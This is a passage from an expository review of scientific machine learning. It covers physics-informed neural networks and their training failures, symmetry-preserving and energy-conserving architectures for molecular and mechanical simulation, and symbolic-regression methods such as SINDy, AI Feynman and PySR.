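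Making the law itself a hard constraint is much harder, because the network would have to satisfy a differential equation at every point for every setting of its parameters. But some laws allow it, such as conservation of mass in an incompressible two-dimensional fluid, which requires u_x + v_y = 0, where u and v are the components of velocity. If a network outputs a single function ψ, and software computes u as its slope in the y direction and v as minus its slope in the x direction, the two terms always cancel. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017) uses this method and leaves the other equations of fluid motion as penalties. Architectures that conserve energy by design extend the same idea.

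### Estimating the constants

Part II covers the inverse use, in which the researcher treats the constants in the equation as unknowns and training adjusts them along with the network's parameters. For the decay law u' = −ku, measurements of 1 at t = 0 and 0.5 at t = 1 imply that k is about 0.693. Without measurements, training could not determine k, because u = 0 satisfies the law for every k.

Raissi and colleagues estimated the two constants in Burgers' equation, whose true values were 1 and about 0.0032. With 2,000 exact measurements, the errors were 0.1% and 0.5%. With 10% noise, they were 0.1% and 6.4%. The second constant is harder to estimate, and its error was 14% with only 500 exact measurements. Network size also affected accuracy. A network with two layers of ten neurons got the second constant wrong by 104%, even with 2,000 exact measurements.

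A more realistic test used simulated flow past a cylinder, which follows the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. From 5,000 velocity measurements, the network recovered the two constants in the equations with errors of 0.08% and 4.7%. It also reproduced the pattern of pressure in the fluid, apart from a constant offset. The training data contained no pressures, but the network could infer them from the velocities because the equations in the loss relate the two.

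Estimating constants from data is probably the most attractive feature of PINNs for science, but there is little evidence that they do it better than older methods. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) audited the 2019 paper and found no comparison with established methods, such as the variational methods used in weather forecasting. The user must also supply the form of the equation first. Finding that form is a separate problem, which symbolic regression addresses.

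### Why training fails

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested PINNs on equations with simple known solutions. One was the convection equation, u_t + βu_x = 0, which describes a pattern moving at speed β without changing shape. They started with a sine wave, so the correct answer was the same wave, shifted. They used a network with four layers of 50 neurons, tried many step sizes for the training algorithm, and averaged errors over at least ten random starts.

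| Speed β | Relative error, standard training | Relative error, curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

For comparison, a network that returned zero everywhere would have a relative error of 100%. It would also satisfy the convection equation, because any constant does. The reaction equation u_t = ρu(1 − u), which describes growth that levels off, led to a similar failure. When ρ was large, the trained network returned the same value everywhere and did not match the true solution even at the earliest times. Both u = 0 and u = 1 have zero residual in this equation, so these failures look much like the wrong answer to u' = −u.

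The second column of errors comes from a remedy called curriculum training. Krishnapriyan and colleagues first trained the network on a slow wave, then used the resulting parameters to start training on a slightly faster one, and so on up to the target speed. The architecture stayed the same, so the original network must have been able to represent the solution, but training had failed to find it. A second remedy was to split the time period into short segments and solve them in order, much as classical solvers usually advance in time steps. On an equation that combines reaction with diffusion, this reduced the error from 93.5% to 2.4%.

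Krishnapriyan and colleagues also plotted how the loss varies around the trained parameters. The surface was smooth for slow waves but rugged for fast ones, where the training algorithm got stuck while the loss was still high. A smaller λ made the surface smoother, but the solutions then violated the equation, so tuning λ changed the error without solving the problem.

The trouble arises partly because derivatives amplify small, rapid ripples. Adding 0.01·sin(20x) to a network's output changes the output by at most 0.01 but changes its second derivative by up to 4. A change in the parameters can therefore affect the residual far more than the boundary error, and training then mostly reduces the residual. *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in physics-informed neural networks* (Wang, 2020) traced failures to such unbalanced gradients, which determine how training changes each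 parameter. The paper proposed balancing the gradients by adjusting the weights of the loss terms during training. It reported that this method, combined with a new architecture, improved accuracy by 50 to 100 times.

*Physics and Equality Constrained Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) points out two problems with automatic weighting. When the gradient of one term approaches zero, the method can make that term's weight so large that training diverges. It also requires a separate gradient calculation for every term. The paper proposes using equality constraints instead of tuned weights, but training can still fail with constraints. In one experiment in *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method* (2025), the network satisfied the boundary conditions automatically, yet all five runs ended at a trivial solution, where the loss was flat but not at its minimum.

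### Comparisons with ordinary solvers

Because the forward use starts with a complete equation, a PINN competes with numerical methods that mathematicians have refined for decades. One of these, the finite element method, divides a region into small pieces and approximates the solution by a simple function on each piece. Grossmann, Komorowska and colleagues (2023), in *Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks beat the Finite Element Method?*, compared PINNs with finite elements on several equations in one, two and three dimensions. Considering solution time and accuracy together, they found that PINNs did not outperform finite elements. *Beyond Data-Driven* (2026), a later review, finds that for linear problems with simple shapes, classical solvers reach the limits of computer arithmetic with much less computation.

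Published results can make machine learning solvers look better than they are. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast but inaccurate network with a slow, highly accurate solver, although the solver could also have run faster at lower accuracy. Others chose an inefficient solver. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver performed better in seven. One method reported to be 24 times faster than a standard solver was 10 times slower than the stronger baseline.

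McGreivy and Hakim excluded PINNs from the 79% because researchers already knew that they were slower than standard solvers at forward problems, often by orders of magnitude. They instead examined a random sample of 60 PINN articles about fluids and found that only seven compared the method's speed or computing requirements with those of a standard solver. Among the 76 articles that claimed an advantage, 61 mentioned it in the abstract. This is good evidence of selective reporting on forward problems in fluid mechanics, but weak evidence about inverse problems.

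Better comparisons suggest that the penalty is useful when data are scarce, because knowing the law makes up for missing measurements. *Physics-informed neural networks in the small-data regime* (2026) tested PINNs on the spread of heat, with between 20 and several hundred or more measurements, against other methods including a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes the answer varies smoothly. With 20 measurements, the best PINN accounted for 99.4% of the variation in future temperatures on average, while the Gaussian process accounted for only 27% and was very unreliable from run to run. With 100 or more measurements, the assumption of smoothness was enough, and the Gaussian process forecast slightly better.

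PINNs may also save time when a researcher has to solve many versions of one equation. *Newton-PINet* (2026) describes a network that trains on a family of equations in advance and then adapts to new cases. For Burgers' equation, it adapted in 0.035 seconds, compared with 23 seconds for a standard solver. These times exclude the advance training. If that training took ten hours, for example, the network would save time overall only after about 1,600 new cases. The paper does not recommend the method for solving a single equation.

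### Searching for unstable singularities

Researchers have recently used PINNs to search for solutions that ordinary solvers struggle to find. Mathematicians do not know whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can produce a singularity, a point where the velocity changes infinitely steeply after a finite time. For the Navier–Stokes equations, this question is a Millennium Prize Problem. Some singularities are unstable, meaning that the slightest change in the starting conditions prevents them from forming. A simulation that steps forward in time will normally miss them because its rounding errors are enough to stop them from forming.

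In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) rewrote the equations in coordinates that zoom in at the same rate as the singularity forms, so that its shape stands still and there is no need to step through time. They then had to find both the shape and the zoom rate, which can take only particular values. This resembles an inverse problem, except that the rate is determined by requiring the shape to be smooth rather than by fitting measurements.

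They built much of what they knew about the solution into the network, including its symmetries and the way it fades at large distances. This steered training away from trivial solutions. They also replaced the usual training algorithms with a Gauss–Newton method, which uses information about the loss's curvature as well as its slope. This method requires too much computation for most neural networks, but theirs had at most tens of thousands of parameters. Training with it reduced the largest residual to about 10⁻⁸ in roughly three hours on one processor. For some solutions, a second network learned to correct the first network's remaining error, and in the simplest fluid model the residual fell to about 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. Two years earlier, *Multi-level Neural Networks for Accurate Solutions of Boundary-Value Problems* (2023) had described reducing a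 PINN's error to that limit as very difficult or even impossible.

The search found new unstable singularities in three fluid models, including three for a fluid in porous rock and three for a system closely related to the Euler equations for frictionless fluids. As a check, the researchers counted the independent ways a small disturbance could push each solution off course. As they expected, the first unstable solution had one, the second had two, and so on. These results are numerical and not proofs, but the most accurate are precise enough to serve as the basis for computer-assisted proofs. Wang and colleagues stress that they are not proposing PINNs as general solvers and do not claim any gain in speed.

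A solution can have a small residual and still contain a larger error. The follow-up paper *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (Wang, Léger and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeated training runs on one problem all reached residuals of about 10⁻⁶, but the solutions differed from one another by about 10⁻⁴ on average. The weighting was again the cause, because the solution had a very steep region where even small relative errors produce large residuals. Training therefore concentrated on that region and neglected the rest.

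Putting more weight on the steep region did not help and could make the solution worse. Giving it about a tenth of the weight reduced the residual by a further factor of ten. Wang and colleagues then divided the residual everywhere by the local steepness of the solution, and repeated runs agreed to about 10⁻⁸. With this change they confirmed a fourth unstable singularity in the porous-rock model. For the second unstable solution in the simplest model, the September paper gave a rate of 0.4703, and the follow-up gives 0.4713. The weights thus affected the scientific result as well as the speed of training.

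The singularity researchers tailored each network to its problem, so the same accuracy should not be expected from PINNs in general. *PINNeval* (2026), a benchmark for PINNs, compares three architectures and finds that none is consistently best. Among large networks, the typical error for all three was below 0.004% on a wave equation, but between 1.0% and 1.4% on the hardest of three problems. On that problem, the plainest architecture had the lowest error and trained in about half the time of the slowest.

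### Agreement with known laws

A PINN encodes agreement with a law that scientists already accept, which is part of what Kuhn called consistency. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, argue that machine learning researchers judge a model by its predictions on data held back from training, whereas physicists also want it to connect with other well-confirmed theories and principles. A PINN's loss includes one such connection, which improves on fitting the data alone.

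The penalty depends on the size of the residual and not on the length of the equation, so it does not express a general preference for simple laws. If a researcher replaced u' = −u with u' = −u + 0.3·sin(7t) − 0.1u³, the penalty would push the network towards the more complicated law in the same way. To choose between the two equations, the researcher would have to train a PINN on each and compare them with measurements. The planetary transformer of Vafa and colleagues predicted orbits without learning Newton's law. A PINN for the same planets would follow Newton's law more or less closely, but only because someone had put it in the loss.

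A PINN therefore inherits any mistake in the equation it is trained on. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which checks that a model solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that they are the correct equations for the purpose. A small residual is evidence only that the model solves its equations correctly. For example, glacier modelers often use a simplified equation for ice flow because the more accurate one takes too long to solve. A PINN trained on the simplified equation could reduce the residual almost to zero and still predict the wrong speed for a real glacier.

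Measurements can expose such a mistake, since no solution of a wrong equation will fit enough accurate data. But a weighted loss can also hide it. A heavy weight on the law leaves the disagreement in the data error, as if it were measurement noise, while a light weight lets the network depart from the law to fit the data. A researcher who looks only at the total loss may not notice either. It is safer to report the residual and the data error separately and to retrain with different weights. If no weighting makes both errors small, the training may have failed or the equation may be wrong. Solving the same equation with a classical method can help to tell which.

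## Symmetries and conservation laws built into the architecture

For some laws, a designer can replace the penalty with an architecture that obeys the law for any parameter values. Most of these laws are symmetries or conservation laws, which are closely connected. For example, if the energy of two atoms depends only on the distance between them, moving the pair elsewhere leaves the energy unchanged. The atoms must then also exert equal and opposite forces on each other, so their total momentum stays constant.

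### Equivariance

A function f is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the input and g is a transformation, such as a shift or a rotation. The equation must hold for every input and every transformation of the chosen kind. A function is invariant if these transformations do not change its output, so that f(g·x) = f(x).

The standard example is the convolutional network, long used for images. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position. Suppose a row of six pixels has the values 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, and the filter subtracts from each pixel the value of its left neighbour. The output is 0, 0, 5, −5, 0, 0. If the bright pixel moves one place to the right, the output becomes 0, 0, 0, 5, −5, 0, the same pattern shifted one place. A layer with separate weights for each position could learn to do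 this too, but only from examples with the bright pixel in many places. It would also need 10,000 weights to connect 100 pixels to 100 outputs, whereas a shared filter three pixels wide needs three.

When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it, so the energy is invariant and the forces are equivariant. A network that takes raw coordinates as input has neither property by default, and may predict slightly different energies for the same molecule in two orientations. One remedy is to give the network only distances and angles, which rotation does not change.

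### Learning the forces between atoms

Chemists simulate molecules by computing the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step and repeating. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are too slow for long simulations, so researchers train networks to approximate them. Every training example requires one of these slow calculations, so networks that learn from few examples are valuable.

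*E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues, 2021) introduced NequIP, a network that represents directions as well as distances. Each atom carries a set of ordinary numbers, vectors and more complex directional quantities. Every layer updates these using information from neighbouring atoms, passed through a filter. The filter multiplies a learned function of the distance to the neighbour by a fixed function of the direction. Rotating the molecule leaves the first function unchanged and rotates the second with it. All the filter's trainable weights are in the distance function, so training cannot break the rotational symmetry. The last layer gives one energy per atom. NequIP adds these up and calculates the force on each atom from how steeply the total energy falls as that atom moves. Because the forces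 come from a single energy function, they conserve energy.

Batzner and colleagues trained NequIP on 133 structures of water and ice and compared it with DeepMD, an earlier network trained on 133,500. When training gave nearly all the weight to forces, NequIP's force errors were less than half of DeepMD's in all four parts of the dataset, but its energy errors were larger in all four, once by a factor of about 16. Giving energies more weight reduced the largest energy error ratio to about 5.6, but NequIP's force errors then exceeded DeepMD's in three of the four parts. Counting structures also exaggerates how little data NequIP used, because a structure with 100 atoms supplies 300 force components and an energy.

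NequIP and DeepMD differ in many ways besides equivariance, so Batzner and colleagues also tested NequIP with only its directional quantities switched off. With 1,000 training examples of the aspirin molecule, the average force error was 41.9 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström without directional quantities, 12.9 with vectors and 8.5 with all the directional quantities. In tests on water, including directional quantities also made the error fall faster as the training set grew. The reduced network still respected rotational symmetry because it used only distances, so the experiment shows the value of keeping directional information in a form that respects the symmetry, rather than the value of the symmetry alone.

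The network also did well outside its training conditions in one test. Batzner and colleagues trained it on molten lithium phosphate at 3,000 kelvin, then used it to simulate the solid glass at 600 kelvin. It closely reproduced the distances and angles between atoms.

### Deriving motion from one energy function

Physicists can describe many systems without friction by a single function H, the Hamiltonian, which gives the total energy for any position q and momentum p. Two equations then determine the motion:

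dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a mass on a spring, in suitable units, the Hamiltonian is H = (q² + p²)/2. Hamilton's equations become dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q, so the mass oscillates forever with constant energy.

An ordinary network would learn the two rates of change directly. Suppose it learns them with a small error:

dq/dt = p + 0.01q

dp/dt = −q + 0.01p

The energy then changes at the rate q·(dq/dt) + p·(dp/dt) = 0.01(q² + p²), which is 0.02 times the energy, so it grows as e^(0.02t). By t = 100, after about 16 oscillations, the predicted energy is 7.4 times its true value, although the error in the predicted rates of change was only about 1% at any moment.

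Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, proposed that the network should output one number, H, instead. Software computes the derivatives of H, and training compares them with the observed rates of change. The rate of change of H along the predicted path is:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

This holds for any H, including a wrong one, so no choice of parameters can produce the faulty equations above. Conserving energy keeps a forecast physically possible but doesn't make it accurate. For example, if the network learns H = 0.505q² + 0.5p², it conserves that quantity exactly. Along the predicted path, the true energy rises and falls by about 1% during each oscillation but does not drift. The predicted oscillation is about 0.5% too fast, so by t = 630 the model predicts the mass to be on the wrong side of the spring.

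Exact conservation also assumes continuous time, but a computer has to advance in steps. The simplest method multiplies each rate of change by the step length and adds the result to the current value. With steps of 0.1, this makes the spring's energy grow about 21,000-fold by t = 100, even if H is exactly right. Better integration methods keep this error very small.

Greydanus and colleagues compared their Hamiltonian network with an ordinary one on simulated systems. For a mass on a spring, both learned from 25 short, noisy recordings and fitted the data points about equally well. But over long forecasts, the ordinary network's predictions drifted to the wrong energy, while the Hamiltonian network's stayed close to the right one. For two bodies orbiting each other, the Hamiltonian network's prediction error was about ten times smaller, and its energy error was smaller by several orders of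 magnitude. These were small systems, and *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale* (2025) notes that Hamiltonian networks are still typically applied to systems with few variables.

Lagrangian networks learn the Lagrangian, which for simple mechanical systems is kinetic energy minus potential energy, and derive the acceleration from it. They work with positions and velocities, which is convenient when a researcher can measure velocities but doesn't know the momenta.

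### Where the advantage comes from

A network that conserves energy may forecast well for some other reason. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) separated the assumptions built into Hamiltonian networks and tested them on simulated pendulums, with forecasts 20 times as long as the training recordings.

They first measured how well each network conserved the true energy. Hamiltonian networks did better overall, but only because their forecasts were better. Among networks with equally accurate forecasts, Hamiltonian ones conserved energy no better than ordinary ones, and in both kinds the energy error grew steadily with time. The spring example is more favourable because a spring has only one position and one momentum, so a fixed value of H determines the whole path. A pendulum with several links can take many paths with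 the same value of the learned H, and the true energy can vary along them. Training compares only the slopes of H with the data, and small errors in the slopes can add up to a large error in H.

Gruver and colleagues then trained ordinary networks with a penalty for departing from Hamiltonian equations. Even with the best weight on the penalty, forecasts hardly improved.

A much simpler assumption did help, namely that position changes only through velocity and forces change only the velocity. Gruver and colleagues call this second-order structure. Hamiltonian networks usually include it because they learn kinetic and potential energy separately. When Gruver and colleagues built it into an ordinary network, which then had to learn only the acceleration, the network's forecasts became about as good as a Hamiltonian network's on many systems. In the spring example, this assumption sets dq/dt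 = p, which removes one of the two errors. The energy then grows 2.7-fold by t = 100 instead of 7.4-fold.

A gap remained for systems described by angles, such as a chain of rigid links. In these coordinates the formula for the energy is much shorter than the formula for the acceleration, so the energy is easier to learn. The gap disappeared for pendulums with springs, described by ordinary coordinates, because the two formulas are about equally complex. This part of the advantage comes from parsimony and depends on the coordinates, just as description length depends on the language.

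A successful architecture usually encodes several scientific values at once, and the one it is named after may contribute little to its success.

### Recovering gravity from orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) also built second-order structure, among other assumptions, into a model of the solar system. They used 30 years of NASA orbit data for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their model was a graph network, which represents each body as a point and each possible interaction as a link between two points. Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) had used a similar method on simulated gravity and springs in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*.

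Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into their network. For each pair of bodies, a learned function calculated a vector from their relative position and one adjustable number per body. The software assigned the opposite vector to the second body, following the third law. It then added up the vectors at each body and divided by that body's number to get its acceleration, following the second law. The vectors could therefore only act as forces, and the numbers only as masses. Using relative positions also made the model equivariant to shifts in position. The researchers did not build in rotational equivariance, but randomly rotated the solar system during training so that the network would learn it.

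The predicted accelerations had an error of about 0.2%, and the forecast orbits were accurate for several months before drifting. The masses, which the training data did not include, were wrong by 9.1% on average. The largest errors were for bodies such as Venus and the small moon Phoebe, which barely affect the motion of the others in the dataset. Lemos and colleagues then used symbolic regression to find a short formula for the learned force, and the best-scoring formula was Newton's law of gravitation. Replacing the neural network with that formula cut the average mass error to 1.6%.

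The planetary transformer of Vafa and colleagues also predicted orbits accurately, but the forces it gave after further training followed no consistent law. The graph network had much less freedom because its design specified that bodies act on one another in pairs, through forces that add up and produce accelerations. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they succeeded only because of these assumptions, and that describing distances on a logarithmic scale also helped. The experiment is good evidence that a network can fill in a missing force law within a framework scientists already trust, but it provides little evidence about whether a network could come up with the framework.

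### Whether large models still need built-in symmetry

A network can also learn a symmetry from data through augmentation, in which the developer applies random rotations to the training examples, as Lemos and colleagues did. Augmentation is attractive in practice because equivariant layers are more complicated and often use graphics processors less efficiently. In the best-known example, AlphaFold 2 constructed a protein's shape with an equivariant structure module, but AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, replaced it with a part that is not equivariant and relies on augmentation. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaFold 3's developers had found no benefit from equivariance.

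Brehmer and colleagues compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one on simulations of rigid objects that fall and collide, using training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. With little data, the equivariant model was far better, but data augmentation closed the gap when the standard model could go through the data thousands of times. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model still had about half the standard model's error at every budget. According to their fitted curves, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

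This advantage may be smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. They also studied only one problem, and their largest compute budget was about a millionth of that used for the largest language models of the time.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger case for equivariance. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures, ranging from an unconstrained network to one with detailed directional quantities like NequIP's. In each case the error fell as a power of the computation used, but it fell faster for the more equivariant designs, so their advantage grew with scale. For example, if one model's error falls as C^(−0.2) and another's as C^(−0.3), using a thousand times more computation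 doubles the ratio between their errors. The pattern also held for actual training time on identical hardware, which answers part of the objection to the earlier study. But every model had to fit on a single graphics card, so it is unclear whether the trend continues for much larger models.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a penalty for violating rotational symmetry, but it did not bring the same benefit as an equivariant architecture. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) reports a more favourable result for learned symmetry, using a standard transformer whose training encourages its internal representations, as well as its outputs, to respond correctly to rotation. On the same collection of molecules, it performed about as well as leading equivariant models and 40% to 60% better than a transformer with augmentation alone. A penalty may therefore be enough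 if it applies to the network's internal representations.

### Simulations with forces that do not conserve energy

Some recent force models have dropped energy conservation as well. They predict forces directly instead of computing them as the slopes of an energy function. This avoids a derivative calculation that makes a model two to three times slower to run and about three times slower to train. But directly predicted forces may contain a small rotational part. If that part always pushes a particle anticlockwise around a circle, the particle gains energy every time it returns to its starting point.

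Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, tested how much it matters whether forces are conservative in simulations of liquid water. With conservative forces, moving atom A changes the force on atom B in the same way as moving B changes the force on A. Their score measures violations of this symmetry, from 0 for fully conservative forces to 1 for forces with no conservative part. A direct-force model they trained on water scored only 0.004, and ORB, a general-purpose model, scored 0.015.

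Even these small violations ruined simulations that should have kept a constant energy. The model trained on water heated the liquid by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), enough to bring room-temperature water past its normal boiling point in roughly 10 picoseconds. ORB, which had not been trained on this dataset, heated it about ten times faster. A conservative model with the same basic architecture kept a steady temperature.

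Simulators often use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds to keep the temperature steady. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately controlled the heating, but it made the molecules diffuse about five times more slowly. Another kind adjusts all the speeds together and disturbs the motion less. With ORB, it kept the average temperature within one degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

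Bigi and colleagues explain why energy conservation is harder to learn than rotational symmetry. A developer can rotate a training example and know the correct answer, but no similar change to the input teaches a model to conserve energy. Training could in principle penalize violations, but computing the penalty exactly takes a number of calculations proportional to the number of atoms. They also expect the problem to shrink as models become more accurate, since the forces in the training data are conservative.

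This may reconcile AlphaFold 3 with the results on water. AlphaFold 3 predicts a structure, and a small dependence on the molecule's orientation has little effect on the result. A simulation feeds the model's output back in as input, often for a million steps or more, so a small error that always adds energy becomes a large one. A developer deciding which laws to enforce should consider how errors accumulate in use as well as the average error on a test set.

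Atomistic models from 2025 differ in whether they build in rotational equivariance. *UMA* (2025) describes a family of large models for molecules and materials that combine many sub-networks in a way that preserves equivariance and keeps the energy surface smooth. The transformer trained to respect rotation has no built-in equivariance. A promising compromise on energy conservation is to combine direct and conservative forces. Bigi and colleagues recommend training a model on direct forces first, because this is faster, and then fine-tuning it to compute forces from an energy function. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who used direct forces in their scaling experiments, recommend the same second stage. Bigi and colleagues also ran simulations that used direct forces at most steps and corrected them with conservative forces at every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of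 a fully conservative simulation, and the runs took only about 20% longer than with direct forces alone.

### When the symmetry is only approximate

Built-in laws can also be wrong for the system being modeled. If the mass on a spring experiences a little friction, so that dp/dt = −q − 0.02p, its energy falls roughly as e^(−0.02t), and only about 14% remains at t = 100. A Hamiltonian network would predict no loss. When Greydanus and colleagues trained their network on recordings of a real pendulum, its forecast roughly conserved energy, although the pendulum slowly lost it.

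Sometimes a symmetry only appears to fail because the input leaves something out. Gravity pulls objects down, so they behave differently in different orientations. Brehmer and colleagues included the direction of gravity in the input and rotated it along with the objects, which made the symmetry exact again.

In other cases the designer can replace the law with a weaker one that is true. For friction, the second Hamiltonian equation can become:

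dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − c·∂H/∂p

If the architecture forces the damping coefficient c to be zero or positive, the energy H can never rise, and training can determine how quickly it falls. *Meta-learning Structure-Preserving Dynamics* (2025) covers architectures for systems that conserve energy and systems that lose it. Gruver and colleagues suggest removing assumptions instead of adding terms. On damped pendulums, their network with only second-order structure matched a Hamiltonian network with an added force term, using a fraction of the parameters and computation.

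A designer can also relax the symmetry. For example, a layer can combine an equivariant part with an unconstrained part, with a penalty on the size of the unconstrained part. The model then departs from the symmetry only where doing so improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. The strength of the penalty amounts to a guess about how badly the symmetry fails. Comparing f(g·x) with g·f(x) shows how far the model departs from the symmetry. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) divides this difference by the sizes of the input and the layer's weights, so that a layer doesn't appear less symmetric merely because its numbers are larger.

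An exact symmetry of the problem may hold only approximately in a computer. Shifting an image by whole pixels loses nothing except at the edges, but shrinking it discards detail. *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* (2019) describes a network that is exactly equivariant to changes of scale for continuous images but not for pixel images. The network's measured error grew when the image shrank by a factor of more than 16.

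Imposing a symmetry can also reduce performance if the training data don't share it. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) tested a network that helps to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. A version that treated all scales alike generalised better to modified families of distributions than an unconstrained version, but performed somewhat worse overall on the family used for training. The paper suggests that the unconstrained version learned the typical scale of the training problems, which helped on those problems but hurt on others. If this is right, tests on familiar problems will tend to understate the benefit of a built-in symmetry, and a developer who expects new conditions should include them in the test.

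## Searching for short equations

Modelers must supply the equation for a physics-informed network and must decide that energy is conserved before using a Hamiltonian network. Symbolic regression searches for the equation itself and favors short formulas, which makes it the most literal way to encode parsimony.

### Choosing terms from a library

SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, looks for differential equations with few terms. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, tested it on several simulated systems, including an oscillator that slowly loses energy:

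dx/dt = −0.1x + 2y

dy/dt = −2x − 0.1y

SINDy has to recover these equations from recordings of x and y:

1. Collect the values of x and y at many times, and measure or estimate their rates of change.
2. Draw up a library of candidate terms. For the oscillator it contained 1, x, y, x², xy, y² and so on up to fifth powers, 21 terms in all.
3. Find the coefficients for which the sum of all the terms best matches each rate of change. This usually gives every term a nonzero coefficient.
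4. Set each coefficient smaller than a chosen threshold to zero, and fit the remaining ones again.
5. Repeat step 4 until no more terms drop out.

The method kept the right two terms in each equation, with coefficients of −0.1015 and 2.0027 in one and −1.9990 and −0.0994 in the other. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) reports that an earlier method by Yao and Bollt did not favour sparse solutions and that its equations generally contained every term in the library.

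A harder test was the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection in the atmosphere. The library offered 56 terms for each of its three equations, and only seven of the 168 coefficients should have been nonzero. SINDy selected the right seven terms and estimated their coefficients to within 0.03% of the true values. When Brunton and colleagues added a lot of noise, the method began to select wrong terms before its coefficients became very inaccurate.

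The threshold determines which terms SINDy treats as negligible. With a threshold of 0.2, SINDy would have deleted the oscillator's friction term and predicted that the oscillator swings forever. The threshold's effect also depends on the units. If dx/dt = 2x² with x in metres, the coefficient becomes 0.02 with x in centimetres, so a threshold of 0.1 would keep the term in metres but delete it in centimetres. Brunton and colleagues recommend trying several thresholds, testing the results on data held back from the fit, and choosing the threshold at which adding more terms would improve accuracy only slightly.

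A short equation can fit the data and still be wrong, as happened with simulated flow past a cylinder. Each snapshot of the flow contained 292,500 numbers, which Brunton and colleagues reduced to three. Two of them, x and y, measured the main patterns of swirling fluid behind the cylinder, and z measured a shift in the average flow. Once the swirls settle into a regular rhythm, z is almost equal to x² + y², so xz and x(x² + y²) have almost the same value. When the training data covered only the settled flow, SINDy produced equations with cubic terms in x and y and no z. When the data also included the flow before it settled, SINDy found terms with at most two variables multiplied together, as expected from the Navier–Stokes equations.

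Specialists had taken nearly 30 years to work out where the apparent cubic terms came from. But SINDy's task was much easier, because Brunton and colleagues took the variable z from earlier work that had explained those terms.

### Building formulas from symbols

Basic SINDy can only add up terms in its library. Newton's law of gravity, written with the coordinates of two bodies, has differences inside squares inside a fraction, and nobody would put that expression in a library without already knowing the law. A more general method builds formulas from symbols, but there are far too many possible formulas to try them all. An alphabet of 10 symbols gives 10 billion strings of length 10, and an alphabet of 20 gives about a thousand times as many.

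*AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) narrowed the search by looking for the kinds of simplicity that physicists expect. The program received a table of gravitational forces and nine other quantities: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. It first used the units to replace the nine quantities with six ratios, such as one mass divided by the other. Then it trained a neural network on the data to estimate values at unmeasured points, which it needed to test for symmetries. The network's output barely changed when certain pairs of coordinates shifted together, so the program replaced each pair with its difference. It also found that the mass ratio contributed a separate factor. This left two small problems. The program solved one by fitting a polynomial, and the other by taking the reciprocal and then fitting a polynomial.

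AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a test set from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while the best earlier software, Eureqa, recovered 71. On a harder set, it solved 90% and Eureqa solved 15%. However, formulas from a physics textbook are especially likely to have the symmetries and separable parts that the program looks for. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reported a version that typically tolerated orders of magnitude more noise.

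Miles Cranmer's PySR uses evolution. It stores each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. The tree for 2.5·cos(x) + y has six parts: a plus sign, a multiplication sign, a cosine, the number 2.5, x and y. By default each part costs 1, so the formula has a complexity of 6. PySR's *API Reference* describes the search, whose main steps with the default settings are as follows:

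1. Start 31 separate populations of 27 formulas each.
2. Pick 15 formulas from a population and compare them. The best one nearly always wins.
3. Change a copy of the winner, for example by adding an operator, replacing a variable or deleting a branch. Occasionally, combine parts of two formulas instead.
4. Adjust the constants of some formulas with an ordinary optimisation method.
5. Record the most accurate formula found at each complexity, and copy some good formulas from one population to another.
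6. Repeat, and return the list of record holders.

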